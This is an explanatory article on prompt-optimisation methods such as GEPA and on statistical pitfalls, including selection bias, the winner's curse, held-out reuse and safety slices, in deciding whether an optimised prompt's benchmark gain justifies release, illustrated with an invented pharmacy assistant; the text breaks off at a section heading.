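# Offline Benchmark Results and the Release of Optimised Prompts: What the Scores Show and What Must Be Checked in Deployment

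## How prompts are optimised, and what a benchmark score measures

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for better instructions to a language model. A language model is a program that continues text, and small changes in the starting text can change its output considerably. For a long time, developers improved prompts by hand, trying a wording, reading some replies and trying another. A prompt optimiser instead proposes new wordings, runs the model with each of them on a stored set of test items, scores the replies and keeps the wording that scores best. The developer then has a new prompt and its score, say 86% where the old prompt scored 80%, and somebody has to decide whether that score is enough to justify releasing the new prompt to real users.

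The text being revised is often a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator (the company running the assistant) places before the user's messages. One system prompt applies to every conversation, which is why *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) calls such prompts "a central control mechanism". The reply also depends on the model version, the tools the model can call, settings such as the randomness of its output, and the code that assembles all of this into a request. Together with the prompt, these make up the configuration. A benchmark score measures the whole configuration, even when only the prompt has changed.

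In a hypothetical example, an online pharmacy has an assistant that answers customers' questions about deliveries, refunds and prescriptions, and occasionally about whether two medicines are safe together. It handles 500,000 conversations a month, of which 2% (10,000) concern medicine safety. The team has 200 test questions, each with a reference answer written by a pharmacist. A second language model acts as judge, marking a reply 1 if it agrees with the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

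A function that turns an output into a number in this way is a scoring rule. Some tasks allow simpler rules, such as an exact match with the reference answer or, for code, a unit test that passes or fails. The benchmark score is then usually a plain average:

S(p) = (1/n) × Σ μ(yᵢ, mᵢ)

Here p is the prompt, n the number of items, yᵢ the reply to item i, mᵢ the reference material for that item, and μ the scoring rule. The invented pharmacy's seed prompt, from which optimisation starts, gets 160 of the 200 questions right, or 80%. The optimiser tries 20 candidate prompts, and the best of them gets 172 right, or 86%. The six-point gain is therefore a net gain of twelve questions. The average weights every question equally, so a wrong reply about a child's dose of paracetamol lowers the score by 1/200, the same as a wrong reply about a delivery slot.

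Developers divide their items into three sets, according to how much information the optimiser receives from each. It has full access to the training items, including the answers and the transcripts of failed attempts. From the validation set it receives only scores, which it uses to choose between candidate prompts. Held-out items, which research papers usually call the test set, are not used to write or choose the prompt. The invented pharmacy's 200 questions are a validation set, so its 86% was measured on the same questions used to choose the winning prompt.

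### GEPA, one round at a time

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is an optimiser that several 2026 papers use or try to beat. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built it to change only prompts, not the model's weights. A developer supplies a seed prompt, training and validation items, a scoring rule and a budget. The budget is measured in rollouts, each of which is one run of the system on one item plus the scoring of the result. Before the first round, GEPA scores the seed on every validation item and stores the score for each item.

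GEPA starts each round by choosing a parent prompt. For every validation item, it finds the best score so far and lists the candidates that reached it. It drops any candidate if another scores at least as well on every item and better on at least one. It then draws at random from the rest, with odds proportional to the number of items on which each candidate leads. If the invented pharmacy had only three questions, prompt A might get the refund and delivery questions right, prompt B only the prescription question, and prompt C only the refund question. C would drop out because A does better overall and no worse on any question, and GEPA would draw A two times in three and B one time in three. The surviving set is called a Pareto frontier. GEPA draws from it instead of always refining the leader because a prompt like B may contain an instruction worth building on despite its poor average.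 In tests on four benchmarks, always refining the leader gained 6.05 points over the seed, while drawing from the frontier gained 12.44.

GEPA runs the parent on a small batch of training items (three in the published experiments). It records the transcripts, which include the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers, and any written feedback from the scoring, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed. A language model, called the reflector, then reads the current prompt, the transcripts, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt. If the system contains several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.

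The reflector's instructions are to collect "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", so optimised prompts tend to be long and detailed. One seed prompt in the GEPA experiments was a single line asking for a search query. The optimised version had several headed lists, with advice on spotting the missing piece of a question and a worked example about the population of Madeira. Prompts can grow too long. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that a GEPA prompt for *Terminal-Bench* tasks, in which an agent works at a computer's command line, grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the prompt was named lessons from individual training tasks.

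Next, GEPA runs the rewrite on the same three items. If the average score has not improved, GEPA discards the rewrite. Otherwise, it adds the rewrite to the pool and scores it on the full validation set, which uses most of the budget. GEPA repeats these rounds until the budget runs out, then returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. It uses the frontier only to choose which prompts become parents.

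The number of candidates that reach full validation varies. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, counted nine in one GEPA run and three in another, while SkillOpt, a related optimiser that edits a file of advice for the model, made 20 such comparisons per run. The invented pharmacy's 20 candidates are therefore not unusual. Its subject is also realistic, since *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes using GEPA to find mistakes in clinical text.

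### Reported gains, and a seed that GEPA could not repair

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the model's weights by rewarding the better answers within a group. Both started from the open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The scores are percentages on held-out items.

| Benchmark | Task | Seed prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
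| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | questions that need several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer | checking claims against several documents | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| LiveBench-Math | mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| IFBench | obeying exact constraints on the output | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
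| AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

This is the source of the headline figure, which Agrawal and colleagues give in the 2026 conference version as an average gain of 6 percentage points over GRPO and a maximum of 19. That is a strong result for a method that does not change the model's weights, but the gains are uneven across tasks. Scores on the two document-search tasks rose by 20 and 17 points over the seed prompt. The score on IFBench, where the held-out items impose constraints that the training items do not contain, rose by less than two. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different lines of descent scored 28.23% on IFBench, which is lower than the score without optimisation.

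Gains are also uneven across tasks with newer models, but the pattern differs. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA raised the share of correct answers from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On HotpotQA it improved neither model, and with Qwen it returned the seed prompt unchanged. This is consistent with the 20-point gain in the table, because the earlier experiment required the system to search for documents, while the later one supplied them.

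Optimisation can make a faulty seed prompt worse. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of GEPA on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, starting from what it describes as GEPA's official seed for that task. The seed asks for a structured reply with the final answer in the first field and the worked solution in the second. A language model writes from left to right, so it commits to an answer before doing any of the working. With the small model Qwen3-4B, this seed got 23.81% of the 1,319 held-out problems right, and the optimised prompt got 13.50%. Swapping the seed's two fields by hand, without optimisation, raised the score to 85.59%.

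GEPA's reflector received the failed transcripts throughout the search. Its rewrites instructed the model to break the problem into parts, check each calculation and explain its reasoning in detail, but every rewrite kept the answer field at the top. In the search that Liu and colleagues print in full, the best score on the 50 validation problems still rose from 26% to 38%, so a developer watching only that score would have thought the run a modest success.

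The ten-point fall was seen with only one random seed and one reflector. With GPT-4o-mini as reflector, accuracy ended at 23.43%, about where it began. The failure to find the cause is better supported, because it recurred with both reflectors. Liu and colleagues were also promoting a rival optimiser, VISTA, which reached 87.57% from the same faulty seed prompt. But VISTA works from a list of possible faults that its developers wrote in advance, and the first entry is the fault in this prompt, an answer field that comes before the reasoning. With the list switched off, VISTA reached only 22.97%, so its success depended on its developers already knowing about the fault.

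GEPA handles other defects well. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes an agent that researchers had given a bad rounding rule. GEPA removed the rule and gained 14.4 points on held-out items, averaged over four runs. It gained nothing (−0.3) when it started from a clean version of the same agent. In *ESPO* (2026), which covers seven datasets, GEPA started from deliberately weak seeds and raised the average score from 31% to 71%. Perhaps a bad rule is easy to spot because the transcripts show the model following it, whereas a misplaced answer field looks like poor arithmetic.

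A gain is the difference between the new prompt's score and the seed prompt's, so a large gain may mean that the new prompt is excellent or that the seed was broken. The invented pharmacy's six-point gain could come from a subtle improvement in how the assistant reads questions, or from adding one missing sentence about refunds.

### Why teams optimise each model's prompt

The right choice of model depends on the prompt, so a team can't treat the two separately, even if, with results this mixed, it would rather write one decent prompt and concentrate on choosing a model. Public leaderboards normally run every model with the same fixed wording, which suits some models better than others.

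*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models released in 2024 on eight datasets, five of them from business software, once with a common prompt and once after optimising the instructions separately for each model. The mean Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the orderings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest whose size is disclosed, moved into first place. The order hardly changed (tau 0.95) on a task of sorting user requests into three types, where all the models were already good. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once and ranked only five models, so chance probably accounts for some of the reshuffling.

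More recent evidence from repeated runs supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on eight models, with three runs of each combination, using 559 held-out chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score rose from 26.3% to 33.9%, overtaking GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, which had both started at about 32%. Before optimisation, it cost roughly a tenth as much per call as either. A company paying for 500,000 conversations a month therefore has a reason to optimise prompts before choosing a model. However, four of the eight models showed no significant gain with any optimiser, and one optimiser lowered Luna's score to 23.2%. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used more general benchmarks and found that giving each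 model its best prompt changed the rankings on five of seven.

### Five claims that a score might support

Suppose the invented pharmacy's team writes "accuracy up from 80% to 86%" in its request to release the new prompt. Readers can take this to mean quite different things, listed below from the weakest claim to the strongest. The optimiser's calculations bear directly on the first claim, but a decision to release usually depends on the later ones.

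1. **The prompt did better on these items.** This is a statement about the past. On these 200 questions, with this judge and this configuration, the new prompt got 172 right and the seed got 160.

2. **It will do better on fresh items of the same kind.** The pharmacist could write another 200 questions in the same way, and the new prompt would beat the seed on those too. NIST, the US standards institute, has names for the two quantities at stake. In ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar ones. In the formula above, the average over n items gives way to an expected value over all the items that the same source could produce. Selection bias, the overstatement that comes from reporting the best of several noisy scores, enters here.

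3. **It will do better on real requests.** Customers misspell drug names, ask two things at once and come back the next day with half the context missing. If the six points carried over to them unchanged, and each conversation held one question, 30,000 more conversations a month would get a correct reply. Chess shows how this claim differs from the one about fresh items. When Lesort and colleagues had Flash Lite play from standard openings with an optimised prompt that did better on held-out puzzles, its average loss per move went from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, a difference too small to count as significant.

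4. **Harmful errors will be rare enough.** The claims so far compare the new prompt with the seed. This one sets an absolute limit, and a person has to choose it. Among the invented pharmacy's 10,000 monthly conversations about medicine safety, a harmful error in 1% would mean 100 conversations a month. A prompt can beat its seed on average and still fail such a limit, or even produce more of these errors than the seed did.

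5. **Users will be better off.** Here the subject changes from replies to people. A reply can match the pharmacist's answer and still be so long that the customer gives up halfway, or so assured that the customer never rings the pharmacist about a symptom that the question left out. The claim therefore depends on what customers do after reading the reply, and on what they would have done with the old prompt in place. It also depends on the scoring rule having rewarded something that customers need, since an optimiser can find prompts that please the judge and nobody else.

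## Why the winning prompt's score overstates its gain

If twenty people each toss a fair coin 200 times, the luckiest will get about 113 heads, but we would not expect that person to get 113 again. Something similar happens when an optimiser scores 20 prompts on the same 200 questions and keeps the best. The winner may be a better prompt, but its score probably also reflects some luck with those questions, which will not carry over to new ones. This is selection bias, and a developer can estimate its size before collecting new data.

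### The size of the bias

On each question, the candidate prompt's mark minus the seed prompt's mark is 1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the seed is right, and 0 if both get the same mark. The candidate's apparent gain is the average of these differences. If the two prompts are equally good, the average approaches zero as the number of questions grows. Over n questions, it typically differs from zero by about σ/√n, the standard error, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences.

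The chance that such a candidate lands more than z standard errors above zero shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). Among k candidates, about one should get as far as the point where k × e^(−z²/2) = 1, which is z = √(2 ln k). So the best of k candidates that are no better than the seed has an expected apparent gain of roughly

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

The bias depends much more on the number of questions than on the number of candidates. Quadrupling the questions halves the bias, while going from 20 candidates to 400 raises it by only about 40%.

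Suppose the invented pharmacy's winning prompt and its seed get different marks on 20% of the questions, or 40 of the 200. The winner is right on 26 of those and the seed on 14, a net gain of 12 questions, or six points. Then σ is about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) and the standard error is about 3.2 points. The formula gives 7.7 points, which is more than the six-point gain.

That estimate is too high, because the approximation is poor when k is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives exact values for independent candidates. The best of 4 averages 1.03 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.67 from the formula, and the best of 16 averages 1.77, compared with 2.35. For 20 candidates the exact figure is about 1.87, or 5.9 points, so the team should expect the best of 20 rewrites to appear to gain about that much even if all were only as good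 as the seed. A single prompt chosen in advance, and no better than the seed, would have about a 3% chance of scoring that much higher. With 20 such prompts, the chance that at least one does is close to even.

Luck adds less to the winning score when candidates are not independent, and real candidates are not. Rewrites of one prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and all of them are compared with the same seed. If the seed scored unusually low on these 200 questions, every candidate looks better, which gives the winner no advantage over the others. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 44 to 60% of the noise variance was specific to the individual candidate. With similar proportions at the invented pharmacy, the best of 20 worthless rewrites would average about four points instead of six. The team's result would then look somewhat better than luck, but not by enough to justify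 releasing the prompt.

### Validation gains that reversed, and some that held

Giummarra and colleagues ran experiments with GEPA and SkillOpt that let us compare the bias with performance on fresh items. They gave each optimiser a one-line seed, 150 training items and up to 100 validation items per benchmark, then scored the results on 500 held-out HotpotQA questions and 250 held-out MATH-500 problems.

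For the DeepSeek runs, they also simulated the gains that chance alone would produce. They took the per-item score differences between the winning prompt and the seed prompt, shifted them to average zero, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of k simulated candidates. Repeating this 20,000 times gives the range of gains to expect from an optimiser that has improved nothing. Any team that keeps its per-item scores can run the same check in minutes.

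| Run | Benchmark | Validation gain | Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Held-out change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, GEPA | HotpotQA | +1.3 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek, SkillOpt | HotpotQA | +0.8 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek, SkillOpt | MATH-500 | +6.0 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek, GEPA | MATH-500 | +6.0 | 4.9 | +4.4 |
| Qwen, SkillOpt | HotpotQA | +15.6 | not simulated | −3.2 |
| Qwen, SkillOpt | MATH-500 | +6.0 | not simulated | +3.6 |
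| Qwen, GEPA | MATH-500 | +5.1 | not simulated | +7.6 |

All figures are in points. GEPA's validation gains use a composite score that also rewards correct formatting and completed calls. The held-out changes for DeepSeek with GEPA use the same score. The held-out change for Qwen with GEPA uses only the share of correct answers, so it is not directly comparable with the validation gain in the same row.

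Among the DeepSeek runs, only GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was larger than chance would normally produce in the simulation, and only that gain held up. The gains from both SkillOpt runs on HotpotQA became losses on the held-out questions, and these losses were too large to attribute to chance. In the DeepSeek run, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits. That edit encouraged the model to include qualifying phrases, so it answered "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the reference answer was "8,211". The longer form matched the reference on a few validation questions but lowered the score on many held-out ones.

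The Qwen reversal is harder to explain as luck. Its gain of 15.6 points on 100 items is well above the 9.1 points that chance rarely exceeded in the equivalent DeepSeek run. Different starting points may partly explain the reversal. SkillOpt measured its progress from a prompt with a one-line advice file attached, which scored 62.0 on the validation items. The held-out comparison used the plain seed prompt, which scored 82.2 without the file. An edit could therefore recover many of the points lost by adding the file and still leave the assistant worse than it was with the plain seed. A validation gain is only useful for a release decision if the optimiser measured it against the prompt that users have now.

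### Small validation sets and stricter acceptance rules

Hu and Tang studied a simpler optimiser in many more runs. A language model rewrote its own instructions over 20 rounds. In each round it wrote four new versions, scored them on a small selection set and switched to the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang recorded their hypotheses before the main runs and held out 600 further items for checking. By the end, the score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

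Most rewrites did harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of new versions improved on the current one. This makes the bias worse, because a harmful rewrite passes only when chance raises its score by more than the harm lowers it. A rewrite that is truly one standard error worse than the current version passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is about 1.5 standard errors too high. At the invented pharmacy, a prompt that passed this way would be three points worse than the seed but would look, on average, nearly two points better.

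GEPA's validation scores overstated its gains just as much. Hu and Tang ran it on TREC, which involves sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, and Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages by purpose. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores rose by 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the held-out gains were 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 items, the two measurements differed by at most three points. The overstatement was worst when the starting prompt was already good, because there was little left to gain but luck could raise the score as much as before. When GEPA started from its own best earlier program, its scores on 16 items rose by a further 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

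An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before accepting a change, and Hu and Tang tried several ways of doing so:

- **McNemar's test** looks only at the items on which two prompts disagree, and accepts the new one if the split in its favour would be rare by chance.
- **Select-then-confirm** picks a winner on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half.
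- **A Bayesian gate** shrinks each measured gain towards what rewrites achieved in a pilot run, and accepts the winner if the shrunken gain is still positive.

None of these three rules led to higher held-out accuracy at the end of a run than simply taking the best score. With 16 items, using McNemar's test lost 7.4 points of held-out gain on TREC with the smaller of two models and 12.3 with the larger. The other two rules ended about two points behind on average, which could be due to chance. With so few items, a strict rule rejects most of the real improvements along with the false ones. Hu and Tang also suspect that taking the best score is stricter than it looks, because a prompt that won by luck has an inflated score that later candidates must beat.

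A separate audit, which scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, worked better. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7, using a tenth of the resources the search needed. That is accurate enough to detect a false gain of 20 points, but checking a six-point gain requires several hundred items.

### Correcting the score without new items

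Fresh test items cost money, particularly when a pharmacist has to write the answers. Subtracting the bias from the validation score instead would avoid this expense, and Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, work out how much a developer would have to subtract to be safe. They call the bias that arises when the same examples both choose a prompt and score it "context overfitting".

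Their bound depends on how much information about the scored items has leaked into the choice of prompt (κ). If scores lie between 0 and 1, the expected overstatement on n items is at most √(κ/(2n)). A developer can add up κ from the record of the search. Choosing from a fixed list of k prompts adds at most ln k, and further rounds of choice on the same items add more. Reformatting a prompt without consulting the scores adds nothing, and neither does scoring the final prompt on a fresh set.

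Narrowing a long list of prompts to a shortlist can inflate the winner's score, and this effect is easy to overlook. In a simulation with 64 candidates, Li and Long picked the winner using the scored items, then corrected its score without accounting for that selection. The correction should have been sufficient 95% of the time, but it was sufficient only 57% of the time.

If the invented pharmacy's 20 prompts had all existed before scoring began, κ would be at most ln 20, or about 3, and the bound on the expected overstatement would be 8.7 points. To be 95% sure about this particular prompt, the team would have to subtract about 12 points, leaving 74%, which is below the seed's 80%. A search like GEPA's, which uses earlier scores to decide what to rewrite next, can require a larger correction.

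Such a correction is safe but usually far too large. Li and Long tested 64 prompts on Banking77 with two models. With 64 scored items, the bound on the expected overstatement was 18 points, but the average overstatement they observed was 2.3 points with one model and 2.8 with the other. The bound is nearly exact when the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent. Li and Long's prompts made correlated errors and differed widely in quality, with error rates from 9% to 37% on one of the models. When some candidates are clearly better than others, which one wins depends more on quality and less on luck. The team can't tell from the winning score alone which of these cases applies.

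Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, take a different approach with a method called SIREN. It does need items that the optimiser has not used, but it allows the developer to choose among the final candidates and estimate performance on the same pool. It works in four steps:

1. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and writes no new ones.
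2. The developer splits the pool at random into two halves. Scores on one half determine a weight for each candidate, and scores on the other half, combined using those weights, give an estimate.
3. The developer repeats this with new splits (ten in the published experiments) and averages the estimates.
4. A bootstrap supplies the margin of error. It reweights the items at random, 2,000 times in these experiments, and records how far the average moves. The calculation allows for the fact that each item can affect both the weights and the scores, and it does not require the developer to run the optimiser again.

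In tests of eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, the winner's score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and optimiser. Zhang and colleagues present this gap as the winner's curse, but most of it appears to come from comparing two different ways of choosing a prompt. SIREN's reference value is for a rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, using weights that are nearly equal in the main experiments. A prompt that scores 86% gets only about 6% more weight than one that scores 80%. The gap is therefore close to the difference between the best prompt on the shortlist and the average one, and it would exist even without any luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

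SIREN is a reasonable way to measure how well an optimiser performs as a procedure. But a team about to release a particular prompt wants that prompt's score, and can get it directly by running the prompt on items that nobody has used.

### How repeated looks use up a held-out set

Held-out items stop being held out once their scores influence the prompt. Suppose the invented pharmacy's team collects 1,000 new questions, finds that the new prompt gains only one point, changes a sentence in the prompt and tests it again on the same questions. Those questions are now a second validation set. With 1,000 items the standard error is 1.4 points, so if the team tried 20 independent variants with no real improvement, the best would still show a gain of about 2.6 points. This can happen even if nobody reads the questions, because the scores alone can guide the choice of prompt.

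Silver (2026), in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, shows how hard such tuning is to detect afterwards. He adjusted one prompt by hand until GPT-4.1 solved 80% of ten planning tasks, then adjusted another to lower the score until it solved 30%. Both look like prompts that a sensible person might write. The 80% prompt asks the model to narrate a story in which the agent's actions unfold, while the 30% prompt asks it to work through the plan step by step and includes an example of the output format. A reviewer who saw only the finished prompts could not tell how many versions came before them, so Silver recommends that researchers report as much as they can about the search.

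*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse a held-out set many times while keeping its scores reliable. The developer never sees the held-out items and can only submit prompts to a program that has access to them. For each prompt, the program compares the average score on the developer's own working items with the average on the held-out items. If the two agree to within a threshold, it returns the working score, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the held-out items. If they disagree, the developer has probably overfitted, and the program returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts the disagreement towards a fixed limit. When the limit is reached, the set has to be replaced. A developer whose gains are mostly genuine rarely triggers a disagreement and can therefore test many prompts on the same set.

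Blum and Hardt designed a related method, the Ladder, for public leaderboards. As Li and Long describe it, the leaderboard releases a new score only when an entry improves significantly on earlier ones. Both methods limit how much each evaluation can reveal about the test set, and both suit large test sets better than small ones. On 1,000 questions, a threshold large enough to filter out ordinary sampling error would also hide much of a three-point gain. A team of the pharmacy's size is probably better off with a simpler arrangement, in which someone outside the team keeps the questions and runs one comparison per release.

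### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

A good objection is that machine learning has broken this rule for decades and still made progress. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, observes that statistics prescribed locking test sets in a vault, while practitioners put them on the internet for anyone to use. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he nonetheless considers today's tests fundamentally broken, though fixable. According to a summary of the book's preface on daily.dev, he explains the success of benchmarks by arguing that their useful scientific product is the ranking of models, not the absolute scores.

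Recent experiments support the point about rankings. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose training settings by their test scores on two image and signal benchmarks and three language tasks, and the ranking of the models stayed essentially the same. The scores rose, but often by less than the variation from other sources of noise, and in many cases the procedure picked the same model as tuning on a validation set.

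Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's generalisation gap, the difference between an optimised prompt's validation score and its test score. They report that instructions written by reflection now have a smaller gap than prompts built from worked examples, reversing earlier findings. This is plausible because a general instruction can apply to new questions that a memorised case doesn't cover. However, the advice file that SkillOpt wrote for DeepSeek on MATH-500 included a shortcut for one right-angled triangle, with sides 8, 15 and 17. The file's validation gain was six points, but its gain on the held-out problems was only 0.4.

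A team can often trust an optimiser to find a decent prompt without believing the score that comes with it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, GEPA's real gain on TREC was about 19 points whether it used 16 validation items or 256, even though the smaller set doubled the apparent gain. Checking each candidate on fewer items left more of the budget for writing new ones, which seems to have made up for the poorer measurements. But for MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions, the real gain on TREC fell from 11.4 points with 256 items to 5.8 with 16.

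Rankings remain reliable when all the competitors have had a similar amount of tuning on the same test, because each score is then too high by a similar amount and the excess cancels when one is subtracted from another. This doesn't support the invented pharmacy's six-point gain, because the pharmacy is comparing the best of 20 candidates with a seed prompt that never went through selection. Selection inflates only the winner's score, so the excess remains in the measured gain.

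### What a clean held-out result establishes

Suppose instead that the pharmacist writes 1,000 new questions in the same way as before. The team settles on the winning prompt before anyone scores it on these questions, then runs both prompts once. On 200 questions, only one of the prompts is right. The winning prompt is right on 115 of these and the seed on 85, a gain of three percentage points with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 5.8.

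The gain is now half its original size, but the team no longer has to worry about how many candidates the optimiser tried or how similar they were. It can say that, with this configuration and this judge, the new prompt probably does better than the seed on the kind of questions the pharmacist writes. The improvement may be close to nothing or nearly as large as the original six points. Customers' questions may still differ from the pharmacist's, and if the team then picks out the worst-scoring group of questions, selection bias will again make that group look worse than it is.

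The result also applies only to this prompt. Another run of the same optimiser would produce a different prompt, which would need its own test. Giummarra and colleagues give the same caveat about their MATH-500 gains, because each came from a single run.

Even a gain that holds up may not be the kind of improvement the team has in mind. Giummarra and colleagues examined the held-out MATH-500 problems on which GEPA's prompt changed DeepSeek's result. The prompt turned 18 wrong answers right and 4 right answers wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously used up its output allowance without giving an answer. In the other 6, it had already found the right value but written it in a form the scoring rule did not accept, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case where the new prompt corrected a visible mathematical mistake.

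## Testing the cases where errors cause harm

The invented pharmacy's new prompt beat the seed by three points on 1,000 fresh questions. The pharmacist labelled sixty of these as medicine safety questions when writing them. The sixty form a slice, a subset of cases that a team scores separately, and the new prompt does much worse on it.

| Invented pharmacy's questions | Number | Seed prompt right | New prompt right |
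| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine safety | 60 | 57 (95%) | 45 (75%) |
| Everything else | 940 | 743 (79%) | 785 (84%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 830 (83%) |

The loss is too large to attribute to chance. Even if the new prompt got right all three safety questions that the seed got wrong, it must have got wrong 15 that the seed got right. Two equally good prompts would produce a split as uneven as 15 to 3 less than 1% of the time. If the 60 questions resemble what customers ask, the assistant would give 2,000 more wrong replies about medicine safety every month with the new prompt.

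An optimiser can easily produce such a prompt. An instruction to answer briefly might improve many replies about parcels but also stop the assistant from asking what other medicines a customer takes. The average score still rises, so the optimiser keeps the instruction.

Weighting the questions to match real traffic would make the loss in medicine safety even harder to see. Medicine safety makes up 6% of the test but only 2% of conversations, so the weighted overall gain would be four points instead of three. The team could give safety errors more weight, but at real traffic levels each one would have to count as much as 11 other errors before the total showed a loss. Reporting the medicine safety results separately and setting a limit for them is simpler.

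Real products show similar patterns. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health feature on cases written by clinicians, asking how urgently each patient needed care. Where only one answer was correct, the feature was right about 66% of the time overall and 93% of the time on semi-urgent cases. In emergencies it was right 48% of the time, and otherwise it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 emergency responses came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the feature never understated the urgency in 128 responses. The 52% failure rate may therefore not apply to emergencies in general, but the overall average did not reveal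 the problem with one kind of asthma attack.

### Choosing slices before seeing the results

The invented pharmacy's team could start by listing the ways a reply might seriously injure someone, such as a wrong dose for a child or a missed interaction between two medicines, and have the pharmacist write questions for each. The reference answers need to cover what a reply must include, because the worst errors are often omissions, which a judge would miss if it only checked whether each statement is true. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical tools on requests for specialist medical advice. It found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

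A poor reply puts some users at greater risk than others. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT recommended an acceptable level of urgency in 80% of its responses, but its crisis response was complete in only 12 of 30 cases. Test cases like these need a separate scoring rule, because advice can be suitably urgent and still leave out a crisis line's number.

Accuracy can also vary by language. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used one prompt and one model to detect toxic comments in six languages, and accuracy ranged from 97% in Russian to 72% in Amharic. If only a few customers write in a language, an ordinary sample may contain almost none of their questions, so the team has to collect extra ones.

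Past incidents make good slices because the team already knows the assistant can fail in those ways. But once a developer has used an incident to rewrite the prompt, the original conversation is effectively a training item. The test then needs new questions that involve the same danger, perhaps with another medicine or a less explicit description of the symptoms.

Software can help find groups of test cases that nobody thought of. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) used logs of a coding agent's work to sort test cases into groups of similar cases that the agent mostly passed or mostly failed. After a change to the system, the method runs a few cases from each group and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. It found the groups that had got worse sooner than a random order did, which saves computing time. The ranking doesn't account for how much harm a failure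 would do, so a person still has to choose the safety slices.

Muse and colleagues also describe a strict rule for such tests, under which a release fails if even one slice falls below a threshold such as the previous version's score. Taken literally, this rule would block almost every release, because even when two prompts are equally good, at least one of ten slices will nearly always drop a little by chance. The team therefore needs to decide how large a drop it will tolerate in each slice, and it should tolerate a much smaller drop in a medicine-safety slice than in one about delivery times.

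The team has to make these decisions before seeing any results. Suppose the invented pharmacy's team sorted its 1,000 questions into 20 slices of 50, and the assistant had a true accuracy of 83% on every slice. The worst slice would still score about 73% by chance, which is selection bias again. A team eager to release could also make a high-risk slice look better by deciding afterwards that a failed question about a late insulin delivery belongs under deliveries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends registering the harm categories, the failure rates that the test should detect and the decision rule in advance. If an unexpected slice scores badly, the team should still test it with new questions to find out whether the weakness is real.

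### What a test with no failures rules out

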